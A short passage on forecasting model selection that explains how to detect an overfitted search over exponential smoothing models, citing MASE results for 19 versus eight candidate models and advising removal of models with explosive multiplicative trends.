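A search shows signs of failure when the error on unused data rises as the search widens, or when the winner does worse than the default on a final period that the search did not use. In the same study, choosing among all 19 exponential smoothing models gave a MASE of 1.046, while a reduced set of eight gave 0.942 and took less than a third as long. The larger set included models with multiplicative trends, some of which produced explosive forecasts. A forecaster who sees either sign should remove the candidates responsible and, if that doesn't help, go back to the best model from the pilot.
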